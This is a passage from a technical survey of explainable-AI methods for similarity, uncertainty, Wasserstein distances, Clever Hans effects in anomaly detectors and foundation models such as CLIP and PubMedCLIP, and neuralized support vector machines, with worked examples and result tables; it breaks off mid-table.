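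*An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023) keeps the product form but replaces LRP with Integrated Gradients. It explains each component of the representation starting from a reference input that has zero similarity to everything. The scores add up to the similarity, apart from a numerical error of about 0.001 with 500 integration steps. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey, notes that this method and BiLRP both multiply two matrices of sensitivities but compute those matrices differently. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) extends the Integrated Gradients method to CLIP, a model with separate networks for images and text, so each pair consists of a part of the caption and a part of the image. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World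 Experiments* (2026) uses these scores to predict where people look in a scene.

### Uncertainty as a covariance of explanations

Products also appear when several models predict the same quantity. The variance of the predictions $y_1, \dots, y_M$ of a group of networks, called an ensemble, is a common measure of uncertainty. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, write it as

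$$s^2 = \frac1M\sum_m (y_m - \bar y)^2 = \sum_{m,m'} b_{mm'}\, y_m\, y_{m'}$$

where $\bar y$ is the average prediction and $b_{mm'}$ is $\frac1M - \frac1{M^2}$ if $m = m'$ and $-\frac1{M^2}$ otherwise. The networks themselves stay as they are. Following BiLRP, the method explains each product $y_m y_{m'}$ by multiplying the explanations of the two predictions. If $R_{im}$ is the relevance of feature $i$ for model $m$, and $\bar R_i$ its average over the models, the weighted sum simplifies to a covariance:

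$$R_{ij} = \frac1M\sum_m (R_{im} - \bar R_i)(R_{jm} - \bar R_j)$$

If the relevances of each model add up to its prediction, the entries $R_{ij}$ add up to $s^2$, because the variance of a sum is the sum of all the covariances.

For example, two models might predict that a house is worth 100 and 110 thousand dollars. Size contributes 60 and location 40 to the first prediction, and 80 and 30 to the second. The variance of the predictions is 25. The variance of the relevance is 100 for size and 25 for location. Their covariance is −50 and counts twice, so the total is $100 + 25 - 100 = 25$. The relevance of both features differs between the models, but the differences partly cancel in the predictions.

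Most users want one score per feature, and Bley and colleagues offer two ways to compute it. The first adds each feature's covariances to its variance, which gives 50 for size and −25 for location, so the scores sum to the uncertainty of 25. The second keeps only the variances, 100 and 25, which sum to five times the uncertainty. If the second model had attributed only 20 to location, both models would have predicted 100 and the uncertainty would have been zero, but the variance-only summary would still have given each feature a score of 100.

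### Tests on tables, faces and electricity prices

Bley and colleagues tested both summaries with pixel-flipping on seven regression datasets. They used ensembles of ten networks, and also single networks with Monte Carlo dropout, which obtains varying predictions by switching off random neurons. The average areas under the curve were as follows, with lower values being better:

| Method | Ensemble | Dropout |
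|---|---|---|
| Covariance of LRP, variances only | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| Covariance of LRP, conserving summary | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| LRP applied directly to the variance | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.303 | 0.438 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.482 | 0.510 |

The covariance method reduced the area by 7 and 11 per cent compared with direct LRP, a modest but fairly consistent gain. Keeping only the variances did better than the conserving summary in 13 of 14 comparisons, even though it discards the interactions. Bley and colleagues suggest that interactions depend strongly on the exact feature values and become unreliable once the test has replaced some of them. Pixel-flipping uses only the order of the features, so it would not penalise the inflated total in the house example. It also does not test whether the interactions are correct.

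Another experiment created a known cause of uncertainty. The researchers trained ensembles to classify faces as male or female, leaving out all photographs with eyeglasses in one run and all those with hats in another. In test images, the item left out of training accounted for much of the uncertainty, and its contribution fell after further training on the omitted photographs, as a correct explanation should show. However, the test used the 100 images whose uncertainty had fallen most, where the item was most likely to matter.

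The interactions proved useful in a study of German electricity prices. During a storm in February 2020, the explanation linked high uncertainty to the combination of high renewable production and low demand around midnight. The researchers therefore examined the difference between demand and renewable production, and found that across the whole month, uncertainty was higher when this difference was small. They interpret the ensemble's uncertainty as price volatility, but it might also have been high because such conditions were rare in the 2019 training data.

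In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) independently evaluated the variances-only summary. They note that the derivation requires an attribution method that conserves the prediction and is linear in it, which rules out LIME and versions of SHAP based on random sampling. They compared combinations of uncertainty estimates and attribution methods on wine data and handwritten digits, using eight measures of quality. Gradient-based attributions were more repeatable than those based on removing features, and they responded more reliably when the researchers increased the uncertainty. But the measures agreed too little for any one of them to determine which method is best, so the pixel-flipping results above cover only one aspect of quality.

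### Rewriting the Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance measures how far one dataset $x_1, \dots, x_N$ is from another, $y_1, \dots, y_M$, by the cheapest way of moving the first onto the second. The solution includes a coupling $\pi$, a table of how much of each point $x_k$ moves to each point $y_l$. Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable*, apply neuralization to it. Finding the best coupling takes an iterative search, which has no simple network form, so they run the search first and then treat its result as fixed. What remains is a network with a detection layer and a pooling layer:

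$$z_{kl} = \|x_k - y_l\|_q, \qquad \mathcal{W}_p = \Big(\sum_{k,l} \pi_{kl}\, z_{kl}^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $q = 2$, the first layer computes ordinary straight-line distances. A larger $p$ makes long moves count for more.

The backward pass, called WaX, first divides the distance among pairs of points and then among features:

$$R_{kl} = \frac{\pi_{kl}\, z_{kl}^\alpha}{\sum_{k',l'} \pi_{k'l'}\, z_{k'l'}^\alpha}\,\mathcal{W}_p, \qquad R_i = \sum_{k,l} R_{kl}\, \frac{d_{kl,i}^{\,\beta}}{\sum_{j} d_{kl,j}^{\,\beta}}$$

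Here $d_{kl,i}$ is the absolute difference between $x_k$ and $y_l$ in feature $i$. Both steps conserve the total relevance. Naumann and colleagues set $\alpha$ to $p$ and $\beta$ to the smaller of $p+2$ and $q$. For $p = q = 2$, each feature receives relevance in proportion to its squared difference, as in the one-class support vector machine.

Suppose the first dataset consists of $(0,0)$ and $(10,0)$ and the second of $(1,0)$ and $(11,4)$. The best coupling moves $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ and $(10,0)$ to $(11,4)$. The squared distances are 1 and 17, so $\mathcal{W}_2 = \sqrt{(1+17)/2} = 3$. Attribution assigns 0.17 of this distance to the first pair and 2.83 to the second. By feature, it assigns 0.33 to feature 1 and 2.67 to feature 2, although feature 2 changed for only one point. With $p = 1$, feature 2's share would fall from 89 to 76 per cent.

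The network reproduces the distance exactly for these two datasets but not always for others, whose best coupling may differ. Small changes to the data usually leave the coupling unchanged, but removing an important feature may change it. The rewriting is therefore less general than the one for k-means, which holds for every input.

### What the distances showed about dataset shift

Naumann and colleagues tested WaX on six datasets with five versions of the distance. They kept or removed the most relevant features and recalculated the distance each time, so the test did not rely on WaX's assumption of a fixed coupling. In all 30 combinations, WaX had the best score or was within 0.01 of it. For the common version with $p = q = 2$, removing one feature at a time did almost as well on five of the six datasets, but it requires solving the transport problem again for every feature. WaX had a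 clearer lead for some versions in which the largest differences dominate.

A harder question is whether the explanation recovers how the data really changed. The researchers took measurements from the same places at two times of day, hid which ones came from the same day, and compared each explanation with the true changes. They also used tissue images in two different stains. The table shows the cosine similarity to the truth, with a gap of six hours for the first three datasets:

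| Data | Equal scores | Shift of the means | WaX, best coupling | WaX, uniform coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Electricity | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Appliances | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Stained tissue (Phikon model) | 0.43 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Comparing means misses changes in spread, which helps explain its weak results. WaX came first on every dataset, but only if the better of two couplings is chosen each time. On the electricity data, the optimal coupling did worse than giving every feature the same score, apparently because the data had not moved in the way that minimizes transport cost. Without the true pairs, a user would not know which coupling to trust.

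The explanation can also help adapt a classifier to new data. The researchers used photographs of the same ten kinds of object from four sources. They removed the features that contributed most to the distance between two sources, relative to how much those features varied. A simple classifier trained on one source then performed better on the other. It also performed better than with an earlier feature selection method based on transport, especially on unscaled features.

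When features have no obvious meaning, a variant called U-WaX divides the distance among directions in the feature space. The researchers used it to compare CLIP representations of two collections of celebrity and news photographs, CelebA and Labeled Faces in the Wild. One direction accounted for 26 per cent of the distance and corresponded mainly to the smaller number of young women in Labeled Faces in the Wild. A hundred directions accounted for 84 per cent, including ones for eyeglasses, tennis equipment and a second person in the picture. The researchers named these directions from example images and the closest words, but they describe only three of the hundred in detail, so it is unclear how many of the rest are as easy to interpret.

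### The cost of pairs

The size of a pairwise explanation grows with the square of the number of features. Two images of 128 × 128 pixels have 16,384 pixels each and 268 million pixel pairs between them. Eberle and colleagues pool the pixels into blocks of 8 × 8, which leaves 65,536 pairs, and draw only the strongest as lines between the images. Pooling conserves the total relevance, but drawing only the strongest pairs leaves some of it out. Bley and colleagues group the electricity data into six-hour blocks and consider only interactions between simultaneous values.

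The factorised form avoids storing every pair, but its computation grows with the size of the representation. The VGG-16 layer in the image experiments has 8,192 values per image at this size, so a pair of images would require 16,384 backward passes. Eberle and colleagues reduced this to 200 by projecting the representation onto 100 random directions, which changes the similarity slightly. For sentence representations with 768 values, Vasileiou and Eberle needed about two minutes per pair on one graphics processor. The factors for a sentence do not depend on what it is compared with, so a search system could store and reuse them.

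Explaining a Wasserstein distance involves a different kind of pair, made up of two data points, but the user still receives one score per feature. The main drawback is the computation required. Gradients can be used to get the same result without storing a score for every feature of every pair.

A user who needs only an ordinary heatmap of one input can also explain similarity without scoring pairs of features. Holding the second input fixed and running LRP once on the similarity score gives the same result as adding up the BiLRP scores over the second input's features. The single run takes one backward pass instead of hundreds, but for the two texts at the start it would highlight "car" without showing that "automobile" was its match.

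## Models that are right for the wrong reasons (2020–2025)

A detector can flag the right images for the wrong reasons, as FCDD did when it recognised horse photographs by their fences and watermarks. In classifiers, this Clever Hans effect usually comes from a correlation in the training data. From 2020 onwards, members of the Berlin group looked for the effect in unsupervised models, where they concluded that it comes mainly from the models themselves, though their evidence for this cause is weaker than their evidence that the effect exists.

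### Three detectors and the same defects

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* compared a kernel density estimate, an autoencoder and a deep one-class model, which measures how far an image's activations in a trained network lie from those of normal images. All three can be described as feature extraction, distance computation and pooling, although only the deep model needs feature extraction and only the density estimate needs pooling. The same backward pass therefore works for all three. For the autoencoder, this pass treats the reconstruction as a constant, so it ignores how the input influenced the reconstruction.

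The test images came from MVTec-AD, which marks every manufacturing defect, and from MNIST-C, which contains handwritten digits with 15 kinds of corruption. For each class of image, the researchers measured detection accuracy by the AUC and explanation accuracy by the cosine similarity between the heatmap and the marked defect. They called the difference the Clever Hans score. The highest scores on MVTec-AD, in per cent, were:

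| Detector | Class | Detection | Explanation | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimate | Wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 |
| Deep one-class model | Toothbrush | 96.4 | 20.4 | 76.0 |

The score is crude. A uniform heatmap that covers a quarter of a defect and nothing outside it has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the marked area, so a perfect detector with this heatmap would score 50. A detector that guesses at random would also score 50 if its heatmap missed the defect completely, even though it has no detection success to explain.

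Some individual heatmaps highlighted features other than the defect. On a piece of wood with small holes, the density estimate's relevance went mostly to the grain. On a bottle with a large contamination at its centre, the autoencoder's heatmap marked fine details near the rim. On an open zipper, the deep model's heatmap marked the edge of the fabric instead of the opening. All three detectors had an AUC of 100 on digits with added stripes, but their heatmaps differed, and the deep model's relevance was concentrated on the edges of the stripes.

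### Three different causes

For the density estimate, the researchers derived the failure from the soft minimum. Let $d_j$ be the squared distance from the input to training image $j$, and $\bar d$ the average of these distances. Moving the average out of the soft minimum gives

$$o(x) = \bar d - \frac1\gamma\log\sum_{j=1}^N e^{-\gamma(d_j-\bar d)}$$

In spaces with many dimensions, the distances between random points become similar. If every exponent is close to zero, each exponential is roughly one plus its exponent. The deviations from the average add up to zero, so the sum is roughly $N$, and

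$$o(x) \approx \bar d - \frac{\log N}{\gamma} = \|x-\bar x\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

where $\bar x$ is the average training image. The detector then does little more than compare each image with an average in which the grain of many pieces of wood has blurred together. Any visible grain raises the score.

The approximation also requires a small $\gamma$. For squared distances of 990, 1,000 and 1,010, the soft minimum is 889.8 and the approximation is 890.1 when $\gamma = 0.01$. When $\gamma = 1$, they are 990.0 and 998.9. The failure therefore depends on the bandwidth as well as the number of pixels.

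The score includes everything the autoencoder reconstructs badly, and the autoencoder can reconstruct a large, smooth contamination more easily than normal fine detail. The deep model's network learned to ignore variations that do not matter for classifying objects, but some defects consist of such variations.

Since the detectors failed in different ways, the researchers standardised their scores and averaged them. The combined heatmaps overlapped with the true defects more often. The combined detector had a lower Clever Hans score than the deep model, but also a lower AUC. The deep model's AUC averaged 87.9 over the 15 MVTec classes, against about 63 for each of the others. The researchers ranked the combination first on both measures together. But a drop in detection accuracy lowers the Clever Hans score by itself, and they did not test whether the combination finds new kinds of defect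 more reliably.

### Explaining an anomaly by frequency

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) extended the search to foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build more specialised ones. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2025, but the figures given here come from the August 2024 preprint.

The study's main anomaly detector, D2Neighbors, compares an image $x$ with normal training images $u_j$, pixel by pixel. It uses a kernel density estimate to score outlierness, as a soft minimum over the squared distances $\|x-u_j\|^2$. Kauffmann and colleagues set the stiffness $\gamma$ so that the effective number of neighbours was a quarter of the training set, so the detector is less local than its name suggests. They measured performance by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged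 images that are defective and the share of defective images that the detector flags. D2Neighbors scored above 0.9 on five of the 15 MVTec categories (bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood), and the rest of the experiment used only these five.

The explanation divides the score among the training images by proximity, as in the one-class support vector machine, and then among the pixels by squared difference. Most of the relevance went to the marked defects, but a noticeable part went to the background. To find out why, the researchers added a "virtual layer", which applies the discrete cosine transform to the image and immediately reverses it. This transform writes an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. The score stays the same, but the explanation can now stop between the two steps and assign relevance to the patterns.

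Let $\Delta = x - u_j$ be the difference from one training image, and $v_k$ the pattern with frequency $k$. The patterns are orthogonal and have length one, so $\sum_k v_k v_k^\top$ is the identity matrix, and inserting it changes nothing:

$$\|\Delta\|^2 = \Delta^\top\Big(\sum_k v_k v_k^\top\Big)\Delta = \sum_k (v_k^\top\Delta)^2$$

Each frequency receives relevance in proportion to its term in this sum. One can also split each term among the pixels, so that pixel $i$ contributes $\Delta_i\, v_{ik}\,(v_k^\top\Delta)$ at frequency $k$, where $v_{ik}$ is the value of the pattern $v_k$ at pixel $i$.

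With two pixels there are only two patterns, a coarse one proportional to $(1,1)$ and a fine one proportional to $(1,-1)$. If the input is $(3,1)$ and the only normal image is $(0,0)$, the squared distance is 10, which splits as follows:

| | Coarse | Fine | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Pixel 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Sum | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The sums for pixels and frequencies are never negative, but single entries can be. Smoothing the input to $(2,2)$ would lower its squared distance from 10 to 8. This drop of 2 equals the amount that the explanation assigns to the fine pattern.

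On the MVTec images, most of the true defects appeared in the middle frequencies. At high frequencies, the relevance came from specks on the pills, printed text on the capsules, wood grain and individual toothbrush bristles. Such details rarely indicate a defect, so the researchers suspected that the detector would fail if these details disappeared.

### Better images, more missed defects

For training, the researchers shrank the much larger original photographs to the 224 × 224 pixels that the detector uses. They used a fast method that keeps some pixels and discards the rest, which leaves jagged, noisy detail. They then simulated a later software update by shrinking the test images with antialiasing, which averages neighbouring pixels. Although this improved the images, the F1 score of D2Neighbors fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of missed defects rose from 4 to 26 per cent. The F1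 score fell most for wood, from 0.93 to 0.67, and hardly changed for pills.

The explanations showed that fine detail contributed to the score, but they could not show how many defects the detector would miss without it. The resizing test measured this, but it does not show how much of the loss was permanent. Smoothing lowers the scores of normal and defective images alike, so an unchanged threshold flags fewer of both, and a new threshold might have recovered some of the loss.

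The way the distance adds up pixel differences also matters. Suppose a defect changes one pixel by 1, and noise changes 100 background pixels by 0.1 each. If the detector adds absolute differences (the $\ell_1$ norm), the background contributes 10 and the defect 1. With squares ($\ell_2$) each contributes 1, and with fourth powers ($\ell_4$) the background contributes only 0.01. As this suggests, the $\ell_1$ version lost most and the $\ell_4$ version least:

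| Detector | Original images | After new resizing | Blur, original images | Blur, new resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, $\ell_1$ | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, $\ell_2$ | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, $\ell_4$ | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

PatchCore is a much stronger detector in general use. It passes the image through a trained network, measures the distance from each patch to the nearest stored patch from normal images, and takes the largest distance as its score. Its average fell too, and about three quarters of the drop came from toothbrushes, where it went from 0.89 to 0.64. In the other four categories it lost between one and four points. The researchers suggest that its network responds strongly to the regular bristles and loses the thin, bent ones after smoothing. They based this on the accuracies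 and did not trace PatchCore's scores back to the pixels.

The researchers fixed this by adding an 11 × 11 Gaussian blur at the input, which removes high frequencies before the detector computes any distance. They added it before training, so stored and new images are both blurred. Every detector then performed almost equally well under both resizing methods, and PatchCore improved even on the original images.

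The result confirms that fine detail caused the drop. It is weaker evidence that blurring works as a general remedy, because the test changed the same frequencies that the blur removes. Blurring could also hide fine defects such as hairline cracks, and a simple pixel comparison already worked on the five categories. Blurring does not protect against other changes in the images.

*Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (2025) found that PatchCore and two other detectors became less accurate as the researchers added more noise. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an announcement of the journal article, stresses the less obvious danger that with less noise, a detector may classify every item as normal and raise no alarm.

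### Text in chest X-rays

For foundation models, the study used BiLRP to find which pairs of image regions make two images similar. The first model was PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to radiology images and their captions. The researchers trained a support vector machine on its representation $\Phi$ to detect COVID-19. The classifier's score is a weighted sum of similarities to the training images $x_i$,

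$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \Phi(x)^\top\Phi(x_i) + \theta$$

so it can inherit any flaw in how PubMedCLIP measures similarity.

The dataset simulated the early pandemic, when positive scans were scarce. It combined 2,597 older scans from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all negative, with 342 positive and 193 negative scans from a public collection on GitHub. The classifier reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on positive and negative scans) of 88.6 per cent. It labelled every NIH test scan correctly but wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40 per cent of the negative GitHub scans.

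BiLRP showed that the similarity between positive scans came largely from text printed on both images. LRP heatmaps showed that the classifier used annotations in the upper right corner of the NIH scans as evidence against COVID-19. The negative GitHub scans had different annotations, which likely explains the false alarms. Both methods work without a record of where each scan came from, which is useful because a hospital may not have one.

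The 40 per cent figure rests on only 25 scans, 10 of which the classifier got wrong, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 23 to 59 per cent. The errors could also have another explanation. In the training set, 2,552 of the 2,720 negative scans came from the NIH and every positive scan came from GitHub, so any classifier could gain by recognising the source. Kauffmann and colleagues did not remove the text from the scans or repeat the test with another representation. The heatmaps show that PubMedCLIP's similarities depend on text, and the accuracies show that the classifier fails on one group. It is plausible that the dependence on text causes the failure, but this remains an inference.

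### Logos on trucks and people with fish

The experiments on ordinary photographs tested this link more directly. They compared CLIP with a network trained on labelled images and with SimCLR and BarlowTwins, which learn by giving similar representations to two randomly cropped and recoloured versions of the same photograph. On top of each network, the researchers trained one classifier for eight kinds of truck and another for 16 kinds of fish.

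BiLRP attributed CLIP's similarity score for two images of garbage trucks to a text logo in the lower left corner of both, while SimCLR and BarlowTwins relied on the trucks. For images of fish, all three models relied on the person holding the fish, CLIP on the face and the other two on the body. Only the network trained with labels focused on the fish.

The researchers then inserted the logo into every truck image. They also tested the fish classifiers on images with people only, reweighted so that the presence of a person no longer helped to identify the kind of fish. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

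| Test images | CLIP | SimCLR | BarlowTwins | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 85.0 | 74.8 | 80.2 | 83.8 |
| Trucks with logo | 80.5 | 74.5 | 80.2 | 83.2 |
| Fish | 86.5 | 82.2 | 83.1 | 86.2 |
| Fish with people | 83.8 | 78.6 | 75.6 | 84.2 |
| Fish without people | 82.5 | 78.4 | 81.1 | 81.9 |

The logo test is the clearest result in this part of the study, because only one thing changed. CLIP lost 4.5 points, about 18 of 400 images, and the other models lost less than one. Moreover, 55 per cent of CLIP's errors were now trucks of other kinds that it classified as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15 per cent for the other models. (The text of the supplement gives slightly different accuracies from its table, such as 86.6 for CLIP on the original trucks, but describes a similar fall.)

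The fish results are more ambiguous. BarlowTwins clearly did worse on images with people than on those without. SimCLR was equally accurate on both, and the two remaining models did worse on images without people. A model that relies on people can make mistakes in both groups, so SimCLR's result is consistent with the explanation but does not show that people are the cause. The kinds of errors are better evidence, because over 70 per cent of those by SimCLR and BarlowTwins assigned a fish to one of the six kinds that people most often hold in the photographs, compared with 55 per cent for the network trained with labels.

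To repair CLIP, the researchers removed the feature maps in an early layer that responded most strongly to text. Removing one map raised the accuracy on trucks with logos from 80.5 to 83.8 per cent, and removing five raised it to 85.0 per cent, with no loss on the original images. When they removed 20, accuracy fell to 81.2 per cent on both sets of images. The researchers do not describe using separate images to choose how many maps to remove, and they tested the repaired model only on trucks. They did not make a similar repair to PubMedCLIP or to the models that relied on people. BIFOLD's announcement says the flaws can be removed only in some cases.

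Later methods have suppressed CLIP's reading ability more broadly, mostly to defend against attacks that use misleading words. *Dyslexify* (2025) switches off the attention heads that pass on text. It improved accuracy by up to 22 per cent on images with added words and reduced it by less than 1 per cent on ordinary ones. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) suppresses text-related features in the last layer and raised accuracy on three benchmarks by between 4 and 25 points. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) finds the relevant heads without labels and reports improvements of up to 46.9 per cent. These results support the diagnosis that separable parts of CLIP process text, and show that one can find these parts without using BiLRP to explain similarity.

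### The learning method or the data

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that unsupervised Clever Hans effects arise less from the data than from the model and its learning algorithm. For SimCLR and BarlowTwins, they point to the random crops used in training. A person in the centre of a photograph usually appears in both crops, so recognising the person is enough to match the crops. CLIP is trained to match images with captions, which often name the words or people in the picture.

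The comparison between models supports this only partly. CLIP differed from the other models in both its learning method and its training data, which were image–text pairs from the internet. The network trained with labels had an advantage because its labels came from ImageNet, which includes the trucks and fish used in the test.

A better test keeps the learning method fixed and changes the data. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, had already done this. They found that more than half of the images in LAION-2B, a dataset of two billion image–text pairs, contain text, and that about 30 per cent of the words in the captions also appear in the images (counting near matches). They then trained a CLIP model on 107 million pairs from which they had removed every image with detected text. To measure how well a model reads, they computed the similarity between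 a written word and a picture of that word on a blank background:

| Model | Training pairs | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without text in its images | 107 million | 0.163 |
| CLIP on unfiltered web data | 128 million | 0.268 |
| Original CLIP | 400 million | 0.317 |
| OpenCLIP on LAION-2B | 2 billion | 0.368 |

The unfiltered model had a similar amount of data, so the smaller dataset alone does not explain the low score in the first row. In smaller experiments, Lin and colleagues trained models with identical settings on 12 million images each. The model trained only on images with text classified 13 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, against 41 per cent for the one trained on images without text. The data therefore matter a great deal. CLIP's learning method also contributes, because it rewards any feature that links an image to its caption, and printed words are a useful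 feature in web data. The two causes are hard to separate because the original CLIP was used to decide which pairs to keep in LAION-2B, so its bias towards text shaped the data for later models.

The 2020 study attributed the anomaly detector's reliance on wood grain to the structure of its density estimate. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, examined a similar explanation of the same detector and attributed the reliance to a spurious correlation between grain and defects in the test images. The two accounts are compatible. The structure explains why grain raises the anomaly score, but not why the detector reaches an AUC of 94.7. Grain can separate good wood from defective wood only if it differs between them. Ruff and colleagues suggest adding images of defective wood without stripes and normal wood with them, or changing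 the model. They also warn that equivalent networks for the same detector can produce different LRP explanations, which weakens any inference from a heatmap to the model's structure.

There is a stronger case that D2Neighbors' errors come from its structure. Its distance function gives every frequency equal weight, and no amount of normal data would make it filter out noise. But the high frequencies that caused the errors came partly from the crude resizing of the training images, so the data also contributed.

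### Hospitals, and the limits of heatmaps

Medical images of tissue provide a larger test of both explanations. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. For instance, *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) shows matched samples in which the tiles from one Dutch hospital are markedly more purple than those from another. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that every model it tested strongly represented which hospital an image came from. Biological features outweighed hospital features in only one model, and only slightly. Classifiers built on these models confused types of cancer mainly when the images came from the same hospital.

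*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an evaluation of 20 such models in which those trained on more data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.69), but none was fully robust. The composition of the data may be part of the reason. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that in a major public archive of tissue images, each code for the source of a sample stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so the source reveals the disease. The type of training also seems to matter. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) found that two models trained on images and text encoded less information about the hospital than any of the models trained on images alone, but every model's accuracy fell as the correlation between hospital and diagnosis increased.

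These studies confirm, using far more data than the 25 X-rays, that the flaws of foundation models can reach the classifiers built on them. But they measured the flaws with statistics about known hospitals and did not need heatmaps. Heatmaps are most useful when nobody knows which irrelevant feature to look for, but even then they can miss it. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) note that attribution can overlook a model's sensitivity to scale, position or colour, and cannot highlight a feature that is absent. They add that repairs based on explanations have not yet fully met expectations. Their co-authors include Montavon and Müller, who led the 2024 study.

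Their alternative generates a slightly altered image that changes the classifier's decision. A person, or a model with additional information, then checks whether the relevant feature has changed. If a classifier for blond hair changes its decision when only the person's apparent sex has changed, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. On five datasets, this worked better than the earlier repairs that Bender and colleagues tested. However, it corrects one labelled task at a time, while the repair in the 2024 study was meant to fix the foundation model once, for every classifier built on it.

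## Support vector classifiers, nearest neighbours and kernel regression (2025 onwards)

The COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP was a support vector machine, which learns from labels but has no layers. In August 2025, Bley and colleagues returned to such supervised models. They used neuralization to rewrite two classifiers as networks: the support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, and k-nearest neighbours, which gives an input the most common class among the $k$ closest training points. Both remain popular for tabular data, and engineers and chemists who use them have mostly relied on SHAP for explanations.

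### A difference of two sums

A trained support vector machine has a set $C_+$ of support vectors from the positive class and a set $C_-$ from the negative class, each with a positive weight $\alpha$. An input $x$ gets one weighted sum of bumps from each class:

$$S_\pm(x) = \sum_{\ell \in C_\pm} \alpha_\ell\, e^{-\gamma\|x-u_\ell\|^2}, \qquad f(x) = S_+(x) - S_-(x) + \theta$$

The sign of $f$ determines the class, and $\theta$ is a constant offset. In the earlier example, with a positive training point at $(0,0)$, a negative one at $(4,0)$ and $\gamma = 1$, the gradient at $(0.1, 0.5)$ pointed towards the nearest peak of $f$ and so mostly reflected the irrelevant second feature. Further out, $f$ is almost flat. At $(-3, 0)$ its value is only about 0.0001, although this input lies well inside the positive region.

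The class depends only on which side is larger. Without an offset, $f$ is positive exactly when $S_+$ exceeds $S_-$, so the logarithm of their ratio has the same sign as $f$:

$$g(x) = \frac1\gamma \log\frac{S_+(x)}{S_-(x)}$$

In the example, $g(x) = 16 - 8x_1$. The peaks are gone, and the gradient is $(-8, 0)$ everywhere, with a zero component for the irrelevant feature.

### The network for a support vector machine

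To turn $g$ into layers, one moves each weight into the exponent, as for the one-class model, and obtains an effective distance $d_\ell = \|x-u_\ell\|^2 - \gamma^{-1}\log\alpha_\ell$. Then $g$ is the soft minimum of the $d_j$ over the negative class minus the soft minimum of the $d_i$ over the positive class. The rearrangement used for kernel k-means performs the subtraction first, and $\|x\|^2$ cancels. This leaves three layers:

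$$z_{ij} = (x-m_{ij})^\top w_{ij} + b_{ij}, \qquad h_j = \underset{i\in C_+}{\text{smax}^\gamma}\{z_{ij}\}, \qquad g = \underset{j\in C_-}{\text{smin}^\gamma}\{h_j\}$$

with $w_{ij} = 2(u_i-u_j)$, the midpoint $m_{ij} = (u_i+u_j)/2$ and the bias $b_{ij} = \gamma^{-1}\log(\alpha_i/\alpha_j)$. Each detection neuron compares one positive support vector with one negative one.

Applying the layers in order confirms the formula for $g$. Since $z_{ij} = d_j - d_i$, the soft maximum over $i$ is $d_j + \gamma^{-1}\log S_+$. The soft minimum of this over $j$ is $\gamma^{-1}(\log S_+ - \log S_-)$.

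In a numerical check, the positive support vectors are $(-2,-1)$ and $(-2,1)$ with weight 1 each, the negative one is $(2,0)$ with weight 2, and $\gamma = 1$. At the input $(-1,-1)$, the two detection neurons compute 8.31 and 4.31, and their soft maximum is 8.33. There is only one negative support vector, so this is also the output. The kernel sums are 0.3746 and 0.0000908, and the logarithm of their ratio is again 8.33.

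Most support vector machines have an offset. If $\theta$ is positive, it is added to $S_+$ in the ratio, and if it is negative, its absolute value is added to $S_-$. In the network, the offset becomes one extra member of a pool. Its effective distance is constant, so $\|x\|^2$ no longer cancels in the neurons that involve it, which makes those neurons quadratic. Bley and colleagues restore linearity for the backward pass by placing a virtual support vector at the input and treating its position as fixed.

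This can change an explanation completely. With $\theta = 0.1$ in the first example, the input $(2,3)$ is positive mainly because both bumps are close to zero there and the offset determines the class. With the midpoint as the reference point, the explanation assigns relevance 4 to the first feature and 9 to the second, their squared differences from the negative training point. The second feature now gets most of the relevance, although it could not affect the class without the offset. This is faithful to the model, because with an offset an input can be positive just by being far from all the training points.

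### Keeping the decision but not the score

The network reproduces every class assignment of the support vector machine, but it does not reproduce $f$. Nor can one compute $g$ from $f$, because one is a difference and the other a ratio of the same two sums. The two can even rank inputs in opposite orders:

| Input | $f$ | $g$ |
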